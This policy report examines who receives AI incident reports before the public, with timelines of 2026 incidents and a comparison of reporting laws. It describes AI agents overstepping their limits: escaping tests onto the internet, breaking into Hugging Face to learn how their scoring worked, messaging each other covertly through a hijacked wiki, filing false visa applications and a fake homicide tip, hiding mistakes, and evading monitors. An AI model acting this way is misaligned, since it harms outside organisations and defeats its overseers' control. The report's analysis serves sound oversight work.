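# Advance Access to AI Incident Reports: Who Should See Them First, and Is It Fair?

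## What an AI incident report is, and what it means to see it early

An AI incident report describes an event in which an AI system caused harm, acted without authorisation or went outside its intended limits. The company that built or tested the system usually writes the report, and some people often learn its contents before the public does.

*Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) reports that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, told the US State Department on Thursday 8 October 2026 that a model under test had submitted 20 visa applications through the department's public website. On Friday, Anthropic told the White House about this and other unintended actions by its models, and late that day it published its own report. By this account, the State Department knew about a day before the public did, and the White House knew a few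 hours before.

Early access can last a day or several weeks. During that period, a company can share the report with very different readers, such as the organisation whose systems the model entered, a government office, a rival laboratory or an outside evaluator. Each of them can use the time to do something useful, while everyone else remains uninformed.

### The terms

An *AI incident* is the event itself, in testing or in use. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), voluntary guidance from the US standards institute NIST and two US security agencies, NSA and CISA, defines a narrower category, the "SI control incident". SI stands for super intelligence, the Trump administration's term for AI. In such an incident, an AI agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits or human oversight its operator has put in place.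 The AI system is the source of the trouble, whereas in an ordinary cybersecurity incident a computer system or its information is the target. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* points out that one event can be both, as when an agent breaks into another company's server.

The agencies leave out cases in which an outsider tricked the agent with planted instructions. That suits engineers who want to know why agents stray from their task, but the broader definition is better for deciding whom to warn, because a hospital needs to know that an agent has broken into its records whether or not an outsider tricked the agent. The guidance also has a separate category, the near-miss, for events that stopped short of an incident but created a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. Near-misses often have no *affected party*, meaning a person or organisation whose systems, data or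 interests the incident touched, and so nobody with an obvious claim to hear about them first.

A *first notice* is a short message that an incident has happened, sent before anyone knows its causes. A *full report* is the later account of what happened, why, and what the developer changed. Anyone who receives either one before the public does has *advance access*, and their *head start* is the time between receiving it and public release. In the October case, the State Department had a first notice and a head start of about a day.

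A head start may come with an *embargo*, a condition that recipients keep the information to themselves until a set date or event. A *leak* is any sharing or use of embargoed information outside the agreed group or purpose. A rival developer therefore leaks an embargoed report if it quotes the report in a sales pitch or quietly uses it for its own gain. *Staged disclosure* means releasing incident information to different groups in a planned order. Sometimes a *coordinator* runs the stages instead of the developer, receiving reports and deciding who else should get them and when.

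### One incident, several documents

The term "incident report" usually covers more than one document. Suppose a *frontier developer* (a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models) discovers that one of its agents entered a hospital supplier's ordering system during a test. The paperwork might go like this.

| Day | Document | Reader | Contents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | Internal alert | The developer's security staff | Log extracts and a first guess at the extent |
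| 1 | First notice | The hospital supplier | Which accounts the agent touched, when, and whom to call |
| 2 | First notice | A government office | That an incident happened, and whether it has stopped |
| 5 | Technical note, under embargo | Two rival developers with the same testing contractor | What to check in their own tests |
| 6 | Short public statement | Everyone | That an incident happened and has stopped |
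| 12 | Draft full report, under embargo | The hospital supplier and an outside evaluator | Causes, sequence of events, planned changes |
| 20 | Full report | Everyone | The same, with corrections |
| 75 | Independent report | Everyone | The evaluator's own findings |

The supplier has a five-day head start on learning of the incident and an eight-day head start on learning its causes. The rivals have a fifteen-day head start on the technical detail, if the full report includes it. The government office learns of the incident four days before the public but gets no advance access to the full report. So "the government saw it early" can be true of one document and false of another, and people who argue about fairness may be arguing about different documents.

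Real cases are similar. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, described three cases in which a Claude model gained unauthorised access to an outside organisation's systems, and promised updates if details changed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published on 9 September, covers four. For the July post, the company searched roughly 141,000 transcripts with a method it chose partly for speed, and missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Staff came across these in August while gathering material for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and found the fourth incident in them. A third document may follow, since Anthropic has also engaged METR for an independent investigation, initially lasting eight weeks.

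That history is a decent argument for sending a first notice separately from the full report. If Anthropic had waited for a complete count, three organisations would have had to wait too. But early readers act on an account that may later prove wrong or incomplete, so whoever sends a first notice is also responsible for correcting it.

### Reports, models and flaws

People use "early access" for three different things, and the rules for one do not carry over to the others.

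Early access to an unreleased model means someone outside the company can test it before customers get it. President Trump signed an executive order in June 2026 that set up a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government their most powerful models for up to 30 days before the planned release, according to CBS News. The government is looking for problems that have not happened yet, and it may still be able to stop the release, as the administration temporarily did earlier in 2026 with new models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

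Early access to a software flaw means that someone learns of it before the public does, normally so that the maker can fix it before attackers find out. Flaws in AI systems include jailbreaks (inputs that get a model to ignore its safeguards) and data poisoning (tampering with the data that a model learns from), according to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. A flaw can go unnoticed for years without causing an incident.

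Early access to an incident report means learning about something that has already happened, often to a particular person. The recipient cannot prevent it but can still limit the damage, look for the same problem elsewhere, or prepare for the public's reaction.

The categories overlap because an incident report can describe a software flaw, and that part of the report needs the same care as any other flaw disclosure. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), the October report, names none of the outside organisations, both to avoid exposing vulnerabilities in their systems and because they asked not to be named. Policies for disclosing software flaws cover the first reason but offer little guidance on the second, which concerns the wishes of affected parties.

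Software security has decades of experience with staged release, and pre-release testing of AI models has some track record, but early access to AI incident reports has very little. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* describes the US standards institute's plans to examine what information-sharing and reporting AI incidents require, so official guidance is still at the stage of working out what is needed. Findings from the older fields therefore apply to incident reports only by analogy, and the analogy can fail in several places.

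Secrecy about a software flaw keeps information from attackers who could use it, and it can end after a repair, when the information is mostly harmless. Secrecy about an AI incident may have no such purpose or clear end. If a model sent false statements to a public office, for example, attackers would gain little from knowing that, and no repair would show when secrecy was no longer useful. The recipients also differ, since only the maker of faulty software can fix it, while a government office that reads about a stray AI agent may have decisions to make even if it has nothing to fix. Incidents differ from unreleased models as well, because the developer controls when the public is first exposed to an unreleased model, but that exposure has already begun by the time an incident occurs.

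The analogy is strongest when an incident report contains something that outsiders could exploit and the early readers can fix. It weakens as the report's content gets further from that case, for example when it covers what the company knew and when.

### Sharing, reporting and responding

Advance access can also serve different purposes, and the clearest account of them comes from the industry. *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, a May 2026 issue brief from the Frontier Model Forum, separates three activities that people tend to treat as one.

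Information sharing is the continuing exchange of safety knowledge among developers, researchers, governments and civil society. No particular event triggers it, and information flows in several directions. It depends on trust, because participants hold back if they fear that a regulator, competitor or court will use what they say against them. The Forum's members signed a voluntary information-sharing agreement in March 2025 that covers flaws, threats to models, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm.

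Incident reporting means formally notifying a government body that an event meeting set criteria has occurred. Information goes only from the company to the authority, for the purpose of oversight. A law or an agreement usually requires the report, although companies can also report voluntarily. The criteria matter a great deal, and the Forum wants them to be narrow, with near-misses and lesser events reported through voluntary channels instead.

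Incident response means containing an incident, limiting its effects and recovering from it. The developer's own technical, legal and security teams lead this work in real time and under pressure. Affected parties and outside specialists join as needed.

In the invented timeline, the notice to the hospital supplier is part of response, the notice to the government office is reporting, and the technical note to the rivals is sharing. The supplier's notice has to arrive in time to be useful, even if it is rough. The government's notice has to be reliable enough to support a decision. The rivals' note needs technical detail but not the victim's name. A developer that sends all three the same document on the same day will probably serve at least one of them badly.

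The Forum therefore warns that companies will share less if taking part in a sharing group can trigger a legal duty to report. It also warns that deadlines will produce premature and unreliable reports if they assume the company has already found the root cause, and that a duty to report does not give the receiving office the staff to act on what it receives. The last warning matters when choosing early readers, because giving a report early to an office that cannot act on it protects nobody and adds another place where it could leak.

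The Forum's views should be read with some caution, because its members are the companies that would carry the reporting duties, and narrow thresholds suit them. The brief calls the first year of the sharing agreement promising and credits it with concrete safety improvements, but gives no figures or examples. Its comparison of the three activities lists industry, researchers, governments, oversight bodies, internal teams and affected parties, but not the public. The guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA is instead organized by reader, with separate practices for coordinating with affected parties, notifying government and informing the public. That division is more useful for deciding who hears first, though the Forum's categories better explain why a given reader should hear at all.

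### The conflict

Seeing a report early lets some people reduce harm. The hospital supplier can close the accounts that the agent used, a government office can ask whether other organisations have the same problem, and a rival developer can halt a similar test. They can all act before the public knows, and if the report describes an unfixed weakness, publishing it could increase the harm.

Everyone else stays exposed in the meantime. The supplier's customers do not know that an outside agent has been in the ordering system, and other organisations it may have reached do not know to check. Early readers also gain advantages unrelated to safety, such as time to prepare a statement, reassure investors or adjust a product.

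The Super Intelligence Force, the White House unit that took Anthropic's call, told the company to provide "immediate and full transparency to the entities involved and the public". Taken literally, that leaves almost no room to give anyone early access, or to withhold the name of an affected organisation that asks not to be identified. Curi and colleagues noted that the statement did not explain how the government would penalise a company that failed to comply, so it is unclear how literally to take it.

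Developers have their own reasons to want fewer people to see a report, and to want them to see it later. A candid report sets out what failed, what the engineers knew and when they knew it. In *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, Hoefer (2026) observes that a plaintiff or prosecutor could find this as valuable as a safety engineer would. An early reader with the power to punish may therefore get a less detailed account than one without it. This argument rests on incentives, and Hoefer does not measure the effect, but it is a reason to ask what an official will do with a report before deciding how much detail to expect in it.

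A head start is also easy to confuse with delay, but a company can notify everyone in a fair order and still notify them all too late. In the same week as the October report, Anthropic told Philadelphia's police that a Claude model had sent them a false homicide tip in July. The police called the two-month delay "unacceptable", as quoted in The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip*. Their complaint was about the time between the event and the first notice, and neither a longer nor a shorter head start over the public would have addressed it.

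### What a disclosing body has to decide

The developer usually holds the information, but a coordinator or tester can hold it too. The UK's AI Security Institute, for example, reported an incident from its own testing of one of Anthropic's models. Outsiders often can't see how these bodies make their choices. In a follow-up letter to Anthropic, the office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US House of Representatives, asks for the company's internal rules on when staff must take an incident to the leadership and report it to affected parties and the government. Usable rules would have to cover five questions.

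1. Whom must it tell? Laws, contracts and prior agreements settle this, and they come first because they limit every later choice.
2. Whom else should it tell? Candidates include other governments, rival developers, outside evaluators, and affected parties to whom it has no legal duty. The case for each rests on what that reader could do before publication that they could not do after it.
3. What should each reader get? A first notice may be enough for one, while another needs the full report, or only the technical part of it.
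4. For how long? The head start can end on a date, or with an event such as a completed repair. Someone also has to decide what happens if the event never comes.
5. On what conditions? A recipient may have to keep the report confidential, use it only for certain purposes, or both. Members of the Frontier Model Forum may use what they receive from one another for nine listed purposes, all tied to safety and security. At the other extreme is the label TLP:CLEAR, which the US agencies put on their October guidance and which lets recipients pass a document on without restriction.

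## Who learned of the 2026 incidents, and when

Four incidents that became public between July and October 2026 show who hears first in practice. OpenAI built the agents in three of them, and Anthropic built the model in the fourth.

Each timeline contains two delays with different causes. The *delay in detection* runs from the event to the day the developer realises that its own system was responsible. The *delay in telling* runs from that day to the first notice. Better monitoring shortens the delay in detection, while the delay in telling depends mostly on what the company decides to do once it knows. Newspaper accounts often add the two together, which can make a company that failed to notice look like one that kept quiet, or the reverse.

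### Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be working through a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers store and share AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's account, cited by Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, the core of the attack began on 8 July and peaked between 11 and 13 July.

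Hugging Face detected the intrusion without OpenAI's help. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, attributes the attack to an autonomous AI system running on an unknown model. By then Hugging Face had reported the intrusion to law enforcement, and it advised its users to replace their access tokens as a precaution. Hugging Face, law enforcement and the public therefore knew about the attack before OpenAI knew that it was responsible.

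On 17 July, OpenAI asked Hugging Face whether the intruder had reached any OpenAI data. On 19 July, an internal alert led OpenAI to start an investigation. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, reconstructs what happened next from a talk that OpenAI staff gave at the Black Hat security conference. On 20 July, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials it had found in the investigation. Hugging Face replied that it had already cancelled them because of the attack. OpenAI realised only then that both companies were investigating the same incident.

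OpenAI (2026) took public responsibility on 21 July, in a post that ended with a friendly quotation from Hugging Face's chief executive. Hugging Face therefore learned who was responsible about a day before the public did. It had reported an unknown attacker to law enforcement, and The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* noted that it was unclear whether Hugging Face would now withdraw the complaint.

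Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, citing the Wall Street Journal, counts roughly ten days from the attack to when Hugging Face learned who was behind it. About nine of those days passed before OpenAI knew, and it then told Hugging Face within a day or so, although the headline suggests that it withheld the news.

OpenAI looks slower if the delay is counted from the first warning signs. Metz and Stone report in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* that agents had reached the open internet by 26 May and that an internal team noticed. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes an alert on 27 June, which on-call staff traced to the agents before deciding that the test could continue. An agent that gets onto the internet without permission is an AI incident under the definition used here, and 56 days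 passed between 26 May and the public statement of 21 July. OpenAI could not have told Hugging Face about an attack that had not happened yet, but it could have warned other developers or a government office that its agents were getting onto the internet.

The details came out in stages. In July, Fortune (2026) reported that other AI executives were demanding more detail, and OpenAI promised a technical report but gave no timeline. On 28 July, OpenAI added that its agents had used four accounts on four other services during the attack, and said it would keep notifying service owners directly. Hugging Face published its own technical account the next day. OpenAI presented its timeline to the Black Hat audience on 5 August, three weeks before it published its full report on 26 August. METR and Redwood Research, another research group, published a separate analysis at OpenAI's request on the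 same day as the full report.

Waiting did produce a better account of the agents' motive. In July, OpenAI said the agents had broken in to get the answers to their test. METR and Redwood later concluded that the agents could already produce answers and were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scoring worked. Hugging Face was still better off having a first notice of the intrusion in July, even though that notice could be wrong about the motive.

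Other affected parties waited longer. On 5 September, 47 days after tracing the attack to itself, OpenAI was still notifying parties its models had affected "in less significant ways", according to a company statement reproduced in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*. Giving a single date for "notice to the affected party" can obscure the fact that many smaller victims were notified later.

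### The German wiki

DseWiki is a German-language wiki for software developers that had received about 20 edits in a decade, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). OpenAI agents began writing to it on 24 May and eventually left roughly 17,000 posts, which they used to pass information to one another. A moderator noticed in June and started deleting pages. As at Hugging Face, the victim was the first outsider to notice a problem. But the moderator was a volunteer with no forensic team or press office, and the episode stayed obscure.

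It is not clear when OpenAI found out. Visitors from the company's network in San Francisco began browsing the wiki on 21 June, and the posting stopped the next day. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI and the Wiki Incident*, takes this as evidence that OpenAI knew before the Hugging Face attack. The timing is probably not a coincidence, but it shows only that someone at the company looked at the site and perhaps stopped the agents, not that anyone senior heard about it. Reuters, as summarised in Outlook Business' *OpenAI Rogue Agents Hacked German Wiki Before Hugging Face Fiasco*, reported that OpenAI officials had learned of the incident weeks before the story ran in September.

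The public learned of the incident from people outside OpenAI. Sydney Von Arx, who heads the AI safety non-profit Nightingale, and the researcher Cormac Slade Byrd found the posts in late August while searching for signs of unauthorised agent activity. They and two colleagues published their findings on Friday 4 September, and Reuters ran its story the same day. OpenAI confirmed the incident on Saturday.

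OpenAI says that it asked both Reuters and the researchers to let it see the findings before publication, and that both refused. This reversed the usual positions, since a news agency had advance access to a report about a developer while the developer read it at the same time as everyone else.

104 days passed between the agents' first post and OpenAI's confirmation. If OpenAI discovered the episode at the time of the 21 June visit, detection took 28 days and the company then went 76 days without publicly disclosing it. If OpenAI discovered it later, detection took longer and the period before disclosure was shorter. It is unknown whether the company warned the wiki's operators before September or ever told any government.

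### The Australian Medicare portal

Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI will disclose more incidents of rogue AI models*, lists Australian government websites among the places OpenAI's models reached in mid-2026. One was the portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. This happened on 18 June, and OpenAI discovered it in August and told the Australian government on 10 September. Public disclosure came later, and a parliamentary hearing followed on 6 October. Anyone who needs to rely on these dates should check them against the hearing record.

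The government was notified 84 days after the event. The exact day of discovery is unknown, but detection took between 44 and 74 days, and notifying the government took the remaining 10 to 40. Even 10 days is much longer than the roughly one day OpenAI took in the Hugging Face case.

The affected party was part of a government, so one notice could inform both. The government learned of the incident at most 26 days before the public did, since the incident was public by the time of the hearing. The portal's users had to wait for the public disclosure, though they would also count as affected parties if the agents reached their records.

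### Anthropic's October report

Anthropic's report of 9 October covered the visa applications, the false homicide tip and other unintended actions. In a statement quoted by Business Standard, the White House's Super Intelligence Force said these incidents were discovered in late September. The State Department learned of them on 8 October and the White House on 9 October. Anthropic said it had notified each agency involved.

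Philadelphia's police issued a press release on the morning of 9 October, hours before Anthropic's report. An affected party that learns of an incident before the public can end the head start at any time by announcing the incident, unless it has agreed to an embargo.

If "late September" means the 21st to the 30th, Anthropic took 8 to 17 days to tell the State Department. The police tip dates from July. If Anthropic found it with the rest, it took 52 to 91 days to detect the tip and another 5 to 18 days to tell the police. The police had good reason to object to the total delay, but for most of that time Anthropic did not know about the tip. Immediate notice after discovery would have reached the police at most 18 days sooner.

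### The delays compared

The table gives the main dates. All of them are in 2026, and a range means that the exact day is unknown.

| | Hugging Face (OpenAI) | DseWiki (OpenAI) | Medicare portal (OpenAI) | October report (Anthropic) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Event | 11–13 July | 24 May to 22 June | 18 June | July for the police tip; others unknown |
| Developer's discovery | 20 July | Unknown; possibly 21 June | August | Late September |
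| Notice to affected party | 20–21 July | Unknown | 10 September | 8 October for the State Department; 5–9 October for the police |
| Notice to government | By 16 July, from Hugging Face; from OpenAI, unknown | Unknown | 10 September | 9 October for the White House |
| Publication | 16 July by Hugging Face; 21 July by OpenAI | 4 September by researchers and Reuters; 5 September by OpenAI | Between 10 September and 6 October | 9 October by the police, then by Anthropic |
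| Delay in detection | 7–9 days | Unknown; 28 days if discovery was on 21 June | 44–74 days | 52–91 days for the police tip |
| Delay in telling | About a day | Unknown; 76 days to OpenAI's public statement if discovery was on 21 June | 10–40 days | 8–17 days for the State Department; 5–18 days for the police |
| First outsider to know | The victim | The victim (a moderator) | The government, as affected party | Affected agencies |

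Detection was the longer delay at Hugging Face and in the police case. The same was true at Medicare, even on the assumptions most favourable to OpenAI's monitoring. The wiki may be the exception. The public heard about that incident from researchers and a news agency before hearing from OpenAI.

Governments were not usually the first to learn of the incidents. Hugging Face told law enforcement, and the Australian government and the US agencies heard because AI agents had acted on their websites. The White House is the only clear example of a government office hearing from a developer about an incident on someone else's systems, and its head start was a matter of hours.

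None of the four timelines records an early warning to a rival developer. Rivals may still have been warned privately, since companies in a confidential sharing group would not normally announce what they had passed on.

### How typical the four cases are

According to Mother Jones, Axios reported on 26 September that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which their models had bypassed monitors or other safeguards. The figure comes from unnamed sources, who also said that most of the results were not public and that they knew of no tangible harm. It is unclear what counts as one incident, since a fault that recurs in a thousand test runs could be counted once or a thousand times.

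Even if the true number is far smaller, the four cases are a tiny, non-random sample. They became public because a victim had good security staff, researchers went looking, or a company decided to publish. The table would omit any incident that the victim never noticed and the developer never mentioned. The average of the four delays would therefore be a poor estimate of the usual delay, and the cases can't show whether OpenAI is slower than Anthropic.

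The four cases are enough to show that a victim can know about an attack before the developer does, and that a developer can tell a victim within a day of tracing an attack to its own models. A wait of several weeks therefore needs an explanation. The cases can't show whether earlier notice would have reduced the harm, because nobody can observe what the same victims would have done with more time.

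On 16 September, OpenAI published six further examples of unexpected model behaviour. Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* gives discovery dates for several of them. OpenAI found some on 25 May, one on 9 July and one on 9 August, so it took 114, 69 and 38 days to publish them. The delays differ only because OpenAI found the examples at different times and published them all on the same day. Some of the examples, such as a model that hid its mistakes from the user during training, had no obvious outside victim, so the delay probably did less harm than in the other cases.

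Anthropic had a similar problem detecting incidents before October. Staff came across the fourth case in its September assessment in August, but it dated from January, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. Developers keep records of what their agents do, but they can have a record of an incident without knowing it happened.

By 12 November, CNA was reporting that OpenAI and other AI companies often disclosed incidents weeks or months after they happened, and in some cases only after independent researchers had found them.

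### Why the companies waited

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said on a Politico podcast in October that some of the incidents not yet made public involve security flaws, so OpenAI gives the affected organisations time to fix them and often leaves it to them to go public. This is a sensible reason for telling the victim before everyone else, but it doesn't explain a delay between discovering an incident and telling the victim, who can't start fixing anything until it is told. In the Medicare case, it could explain the delay after 10 September but not the 10 to 40 days before. It also doesn't fit the wiki case very well, since the main damage there was thousands of unwanted posts that anyone could read.

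Leaving publication to the victim also means that some incidents may never become public. Hugging Face and the Philadelphia police both chose to speak, but another organisation might prefer that its customers never hear about a break-in. If the developer then stays silent out of courtesy, the people who were told early keep their head start indefinitely.

OpenAI was reviewing about 50 petabytes of data to establish the full extent of incidents that had affected more than 100 organisations, according to Dnews' *Ο Σαμ Άλτμαν επιμένει να πάρουμε το ρίσκο με την Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, a Greek report on the same interview. Log analysis on that scale is a good reason for a late full report. It can also explain slow detection, because OpenAI can't notify an outside organisation until someone connects an agent's activity to it. Once staff have made that connection, though, they can notify the organisation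 without waiting for the full review to finish.

OpenAI gave a different explanation for the wiki incident. In its statement of 5 September, it said it had historically treated misalignment (model behaviour that departs from what its developers intended) as a research question and written about it in publications. It had followed its security procedures for the Hugging Face incident because that attack damaged the security of both companies. It saw the wiki incident as another instance of behaviour it had already described.

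The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* accepts that this is a real distinction, and adds that the European reporting categories do not clearly cover the wiki either. But the distinction is about what the incident meant to OpenAI, and the moderator who was deleting pages would have wanted to know whose agents were creating them, whichever department at OpenAI was handling the incident. OpenAI conceded in the same statement that it was "past time" to define standards for sharing such incidents, and its September framework followed. Before then, according to Financial Express, the company had also tended to hold examples and publish several together, which suits a research paper but delays telling the people affected.

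Reuters gave a less flattering explanation, that executives kept quiet about the wiki while they were dealing with the fallout from Hugging Face. Engadget's *Rogue OpenAI agents took over a German coding forum* relays Reuters's further claim that employees who wanted to look closely at the incident met resistance from colleagues, including legal advisers. OpenAI called the claim about its legal team false. LBC's *Swarm of OpenAI agents hijacked wiki sites to use as messaging boards* notes that the company did not immediately answer when asked why it had waited. Given the anonymous sourcing and OpenAI's denial, the motive remains unclear, but nobody disputes that OpenAI knew about the incident and had not disclosed it.

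Altman also argued that OpenAI is more thorough in reporting incidents than other companies would be. He said many firms would not report a model that had logged in with a password someone had posted on the web. He may be right, and the company with the most disclosures is not necessarily the one with the most incidents. But outsiders cannot check his claim, because it depends on incidents that other firms have not reported.

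Mowshowitz concludes from the wiki case that the law should require developers to disclose, rather than leave the decision to them. Jacob Steinhardt of the research group Transluce, quoted by The Next Web, wants the technology held to the same standards as other high-risk scientific research. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US advocacy group, told Mother Jones in July that better protection would mean weakening the commercial and geopolitical incentives that keep companies developing.

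A legal duty to report would affect how long a company waits to tell others about an incident it knows of. It would probably have made little difference to how soon Hugging Face learned who was responsible, because OpenAI was unaware of its own part for nearly all of that time. However, a rule that covered escapes onto the internet might have produced a warning in May or June. A duty could have made the most difference in the wiki case, but only if it covered incidents with no security breach and no measurable harm.

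## Finding out who must be told first

California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have passed laws that require frontier developers to report some AI incidents to a public authority. The United States has no federal equivalent. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026), an article for the think tank CEPA, finds that no federal law clearly requires a company to report that its AI agents have broken out of a test.

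The state laws cover fewer incidents than one might expect. According to Fischer and Presta, no breakout so far has clearly met the laws' definition. A company therefore has to check first whether an incident meets that definition, because the deadline and the recipient only matter if it does.

### The laws and their deadlines

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It applies to "critical safety incidents", which fall into four categories. Three of them require actual harm:

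- someone steals or tampers with a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and a person is injured or killed as a result;
- a developer loses control of a model, with the same result;
- a catastrophic risk comes true, which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars in damage.

The fourth category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, even if no one is injured. The deception must happen outside a test designed to provoke it and must show a materially increased catastrophic risk.

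The developer has 15 days after discovering a critical safety incident to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell the police or another authority suited to the danger. The 15-day report can be very short. It must include the date, why the incident qualifies, a plain description, and whether the incident involved internal use of the model.

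New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect at the beginning of 2027. Both use essentially the same definition as California but shorten the deadline to 72 hours.

The EU AI Act has one reporting duty for high-risk AI systems and another for the most powerful general-purpose models. The second matters for frontier developers, who must report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. The Act doesn't set a number of days, but the voluntary EU code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, does. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, and following it is one way to show compliance with the Act.

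| Rule | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Confidentiality | What the public sees |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California SB 53 (in force) | A critical safety incident, in the four categories above | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour notice, the police or another suitable authority | Exempt from public records requests; the state may pass reports to other parts of government | An anonymised annual summary, from 2027 |
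| New York RAISE Act (from 2027) | Essentially the same | 72 hours | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Check the final text | An annual report from the office |
| Illinois SB 315 (from 2027) | Essentially the same | 72 hours | A state agency | Check the final text | Check the final text |
| EU AI Act (in force) | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; a breach of fundamental-rights obligations; serious harm to property or the environment | Without undue delay | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Officials must protect trade secrets and other confidential information | No duty to publish |
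| EU code of practice (signatories only) | Serious incidents, including serious cybersecurity breaches | First report within 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for a cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | As in the Act | As in the Act | No duty to publish |

The code also requires an update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days after that. A signatory therefore doesn't need to know the cause by the first deadline. California asks for a single short report, which the developer may amend later.

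California's deadline runs from when the developer discovers the incident, and the code's deadline runs from when the developer learns that its model was involved. Poor monitoring therefore delays the report without making it late under either rule. In the Medicare case, neither deadline would have started running during the 44 to 74 days before OpenAI noticed what its agents had done.

The duties also fall on the developer, although a contractor running a test may learn of an incident first. Fischer and Presta describe a case in which Google's Gemini model hacked three companies during a test run by an outside laboratory. Google told the public nearly two months later, and only when the Wall Street Journal asked for comment. SB 53 allows members of the public to file reports but does not require contractors to, so a developer that wants prompt notice has to require it in the testing contract.

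Data-breach laws generally apply when someone's personal data has been exposed. Fischer and Presta note that most of the reported attacks by AI agents exposed none, so companies may also be wrong to assume that these laws cover such incidents.

### The Hugging Face breach as a test case

Arnold and Llerena (2026) conclude in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that the state laws arguably would not have required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face breach. They write for the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), a legal research organisation. The breach injured nobody and caused far less than a billion dollars in damage, so the first three categories do not apply. The fourth would apply only if the breach met all three of its elements.

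The agents may have deceived OpenAI, since they ignored the limits of the test and tried to finish it with stolen information. But deception usually implies an intention to mislead, or at least an attempt to hide something, and the agents may just have used every means available to complete the task. When Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, the published accounts did not show whether the agents had tried to conceal what they were doing. METR and Redwood later found that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scoring worked, but this doesn't establish whether they were deceptive, because an agent can pursue that goal openly or covertly.

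The second element is easier to satisfy. The breach happened during an evaluation, but OpenAI had designed that evaluation to measure hacking skill in a closed environment. As far as Arnold and Llerena know, OpenAI had not planned for an attack on a real company.

They think the third element, a materially increased catastrophic risk, is the hardest to meet. An agent that can break into a company by itself is more dangerous than one that can't, but most improvements in capability make an agent more dangerous. The damage at Hugging Face was limited, and causing mass injury or a billion-dollar loss would take several further steps.

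California officials were firmer, saying the breach did not meet the state's mandatory reporting threshold, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September policy brief from the non-profit research organisation GovAI. Their reasons are unclear. The simplest explanation is that nobody was hurt and they did not think the breach showed enough catastrophic risk, but they may instead have decided that the deception element was not met. A similar attack in which the agents clearly hid their tracks might be reportable if deception was the obstacle, but probably not if catastrophic risk was.

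In Europe, OpenAI did notify the authorities, though it is unclear when or what the notice contained. Fischer and Presta report that the AI Office judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. They also doubt that the Act required OpenAI to report the breach. The Act defines a serious incident as one that causes death or serious harm to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, an infringement of fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment, and the breach arguably caused none of these. The Commission's guidance counts cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, but it isn't binding. OpenAI is more exposed as a signatory of the code, which sets a deadline for reporting this kind of incident.

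Suppose that all of these rules had been in force and the breach had met every trigger. OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents on 20 July, so it would have had to report to New York and Illinois by 23 July, to the AI Office under the code by 25 July, and to California by 4 August. It told the public on 21 July, so these deadlines would not have made the announcement any earlier, although the later reports required by the code could have produced more detail.

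The agents' escapes onto the internet in May are even further from meeting the legal triggers, because the agents had not yet attacked Hugging Face.

### Proposals to widen the duty

Arnold and Llerena object that the state laws make a developer work out whether its model was deceptive, and whether the event shows increased catastrophic risk, before it knows whether it must report. Answering those questions often takes an investigation, and the point of a report is to give the authorities enough information to start one. Arnold and Llerena would still require a report for deception or loss of control, but they would also require one when an event is unexpected, reveals advanced capability in a dangerous field such as biology or cybersecurity, or exposes a failure of safety or security.

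They also want the reports to contain more than a date and a brief summary, which would not tell an official how secure the test environment was, whether there had been earlier warnings, how long detection took, or how quickly the developer alerted affected parties. The last detail is especially relevant here, because an authority can't judge whether victims were told in time unless it asks when they were told.

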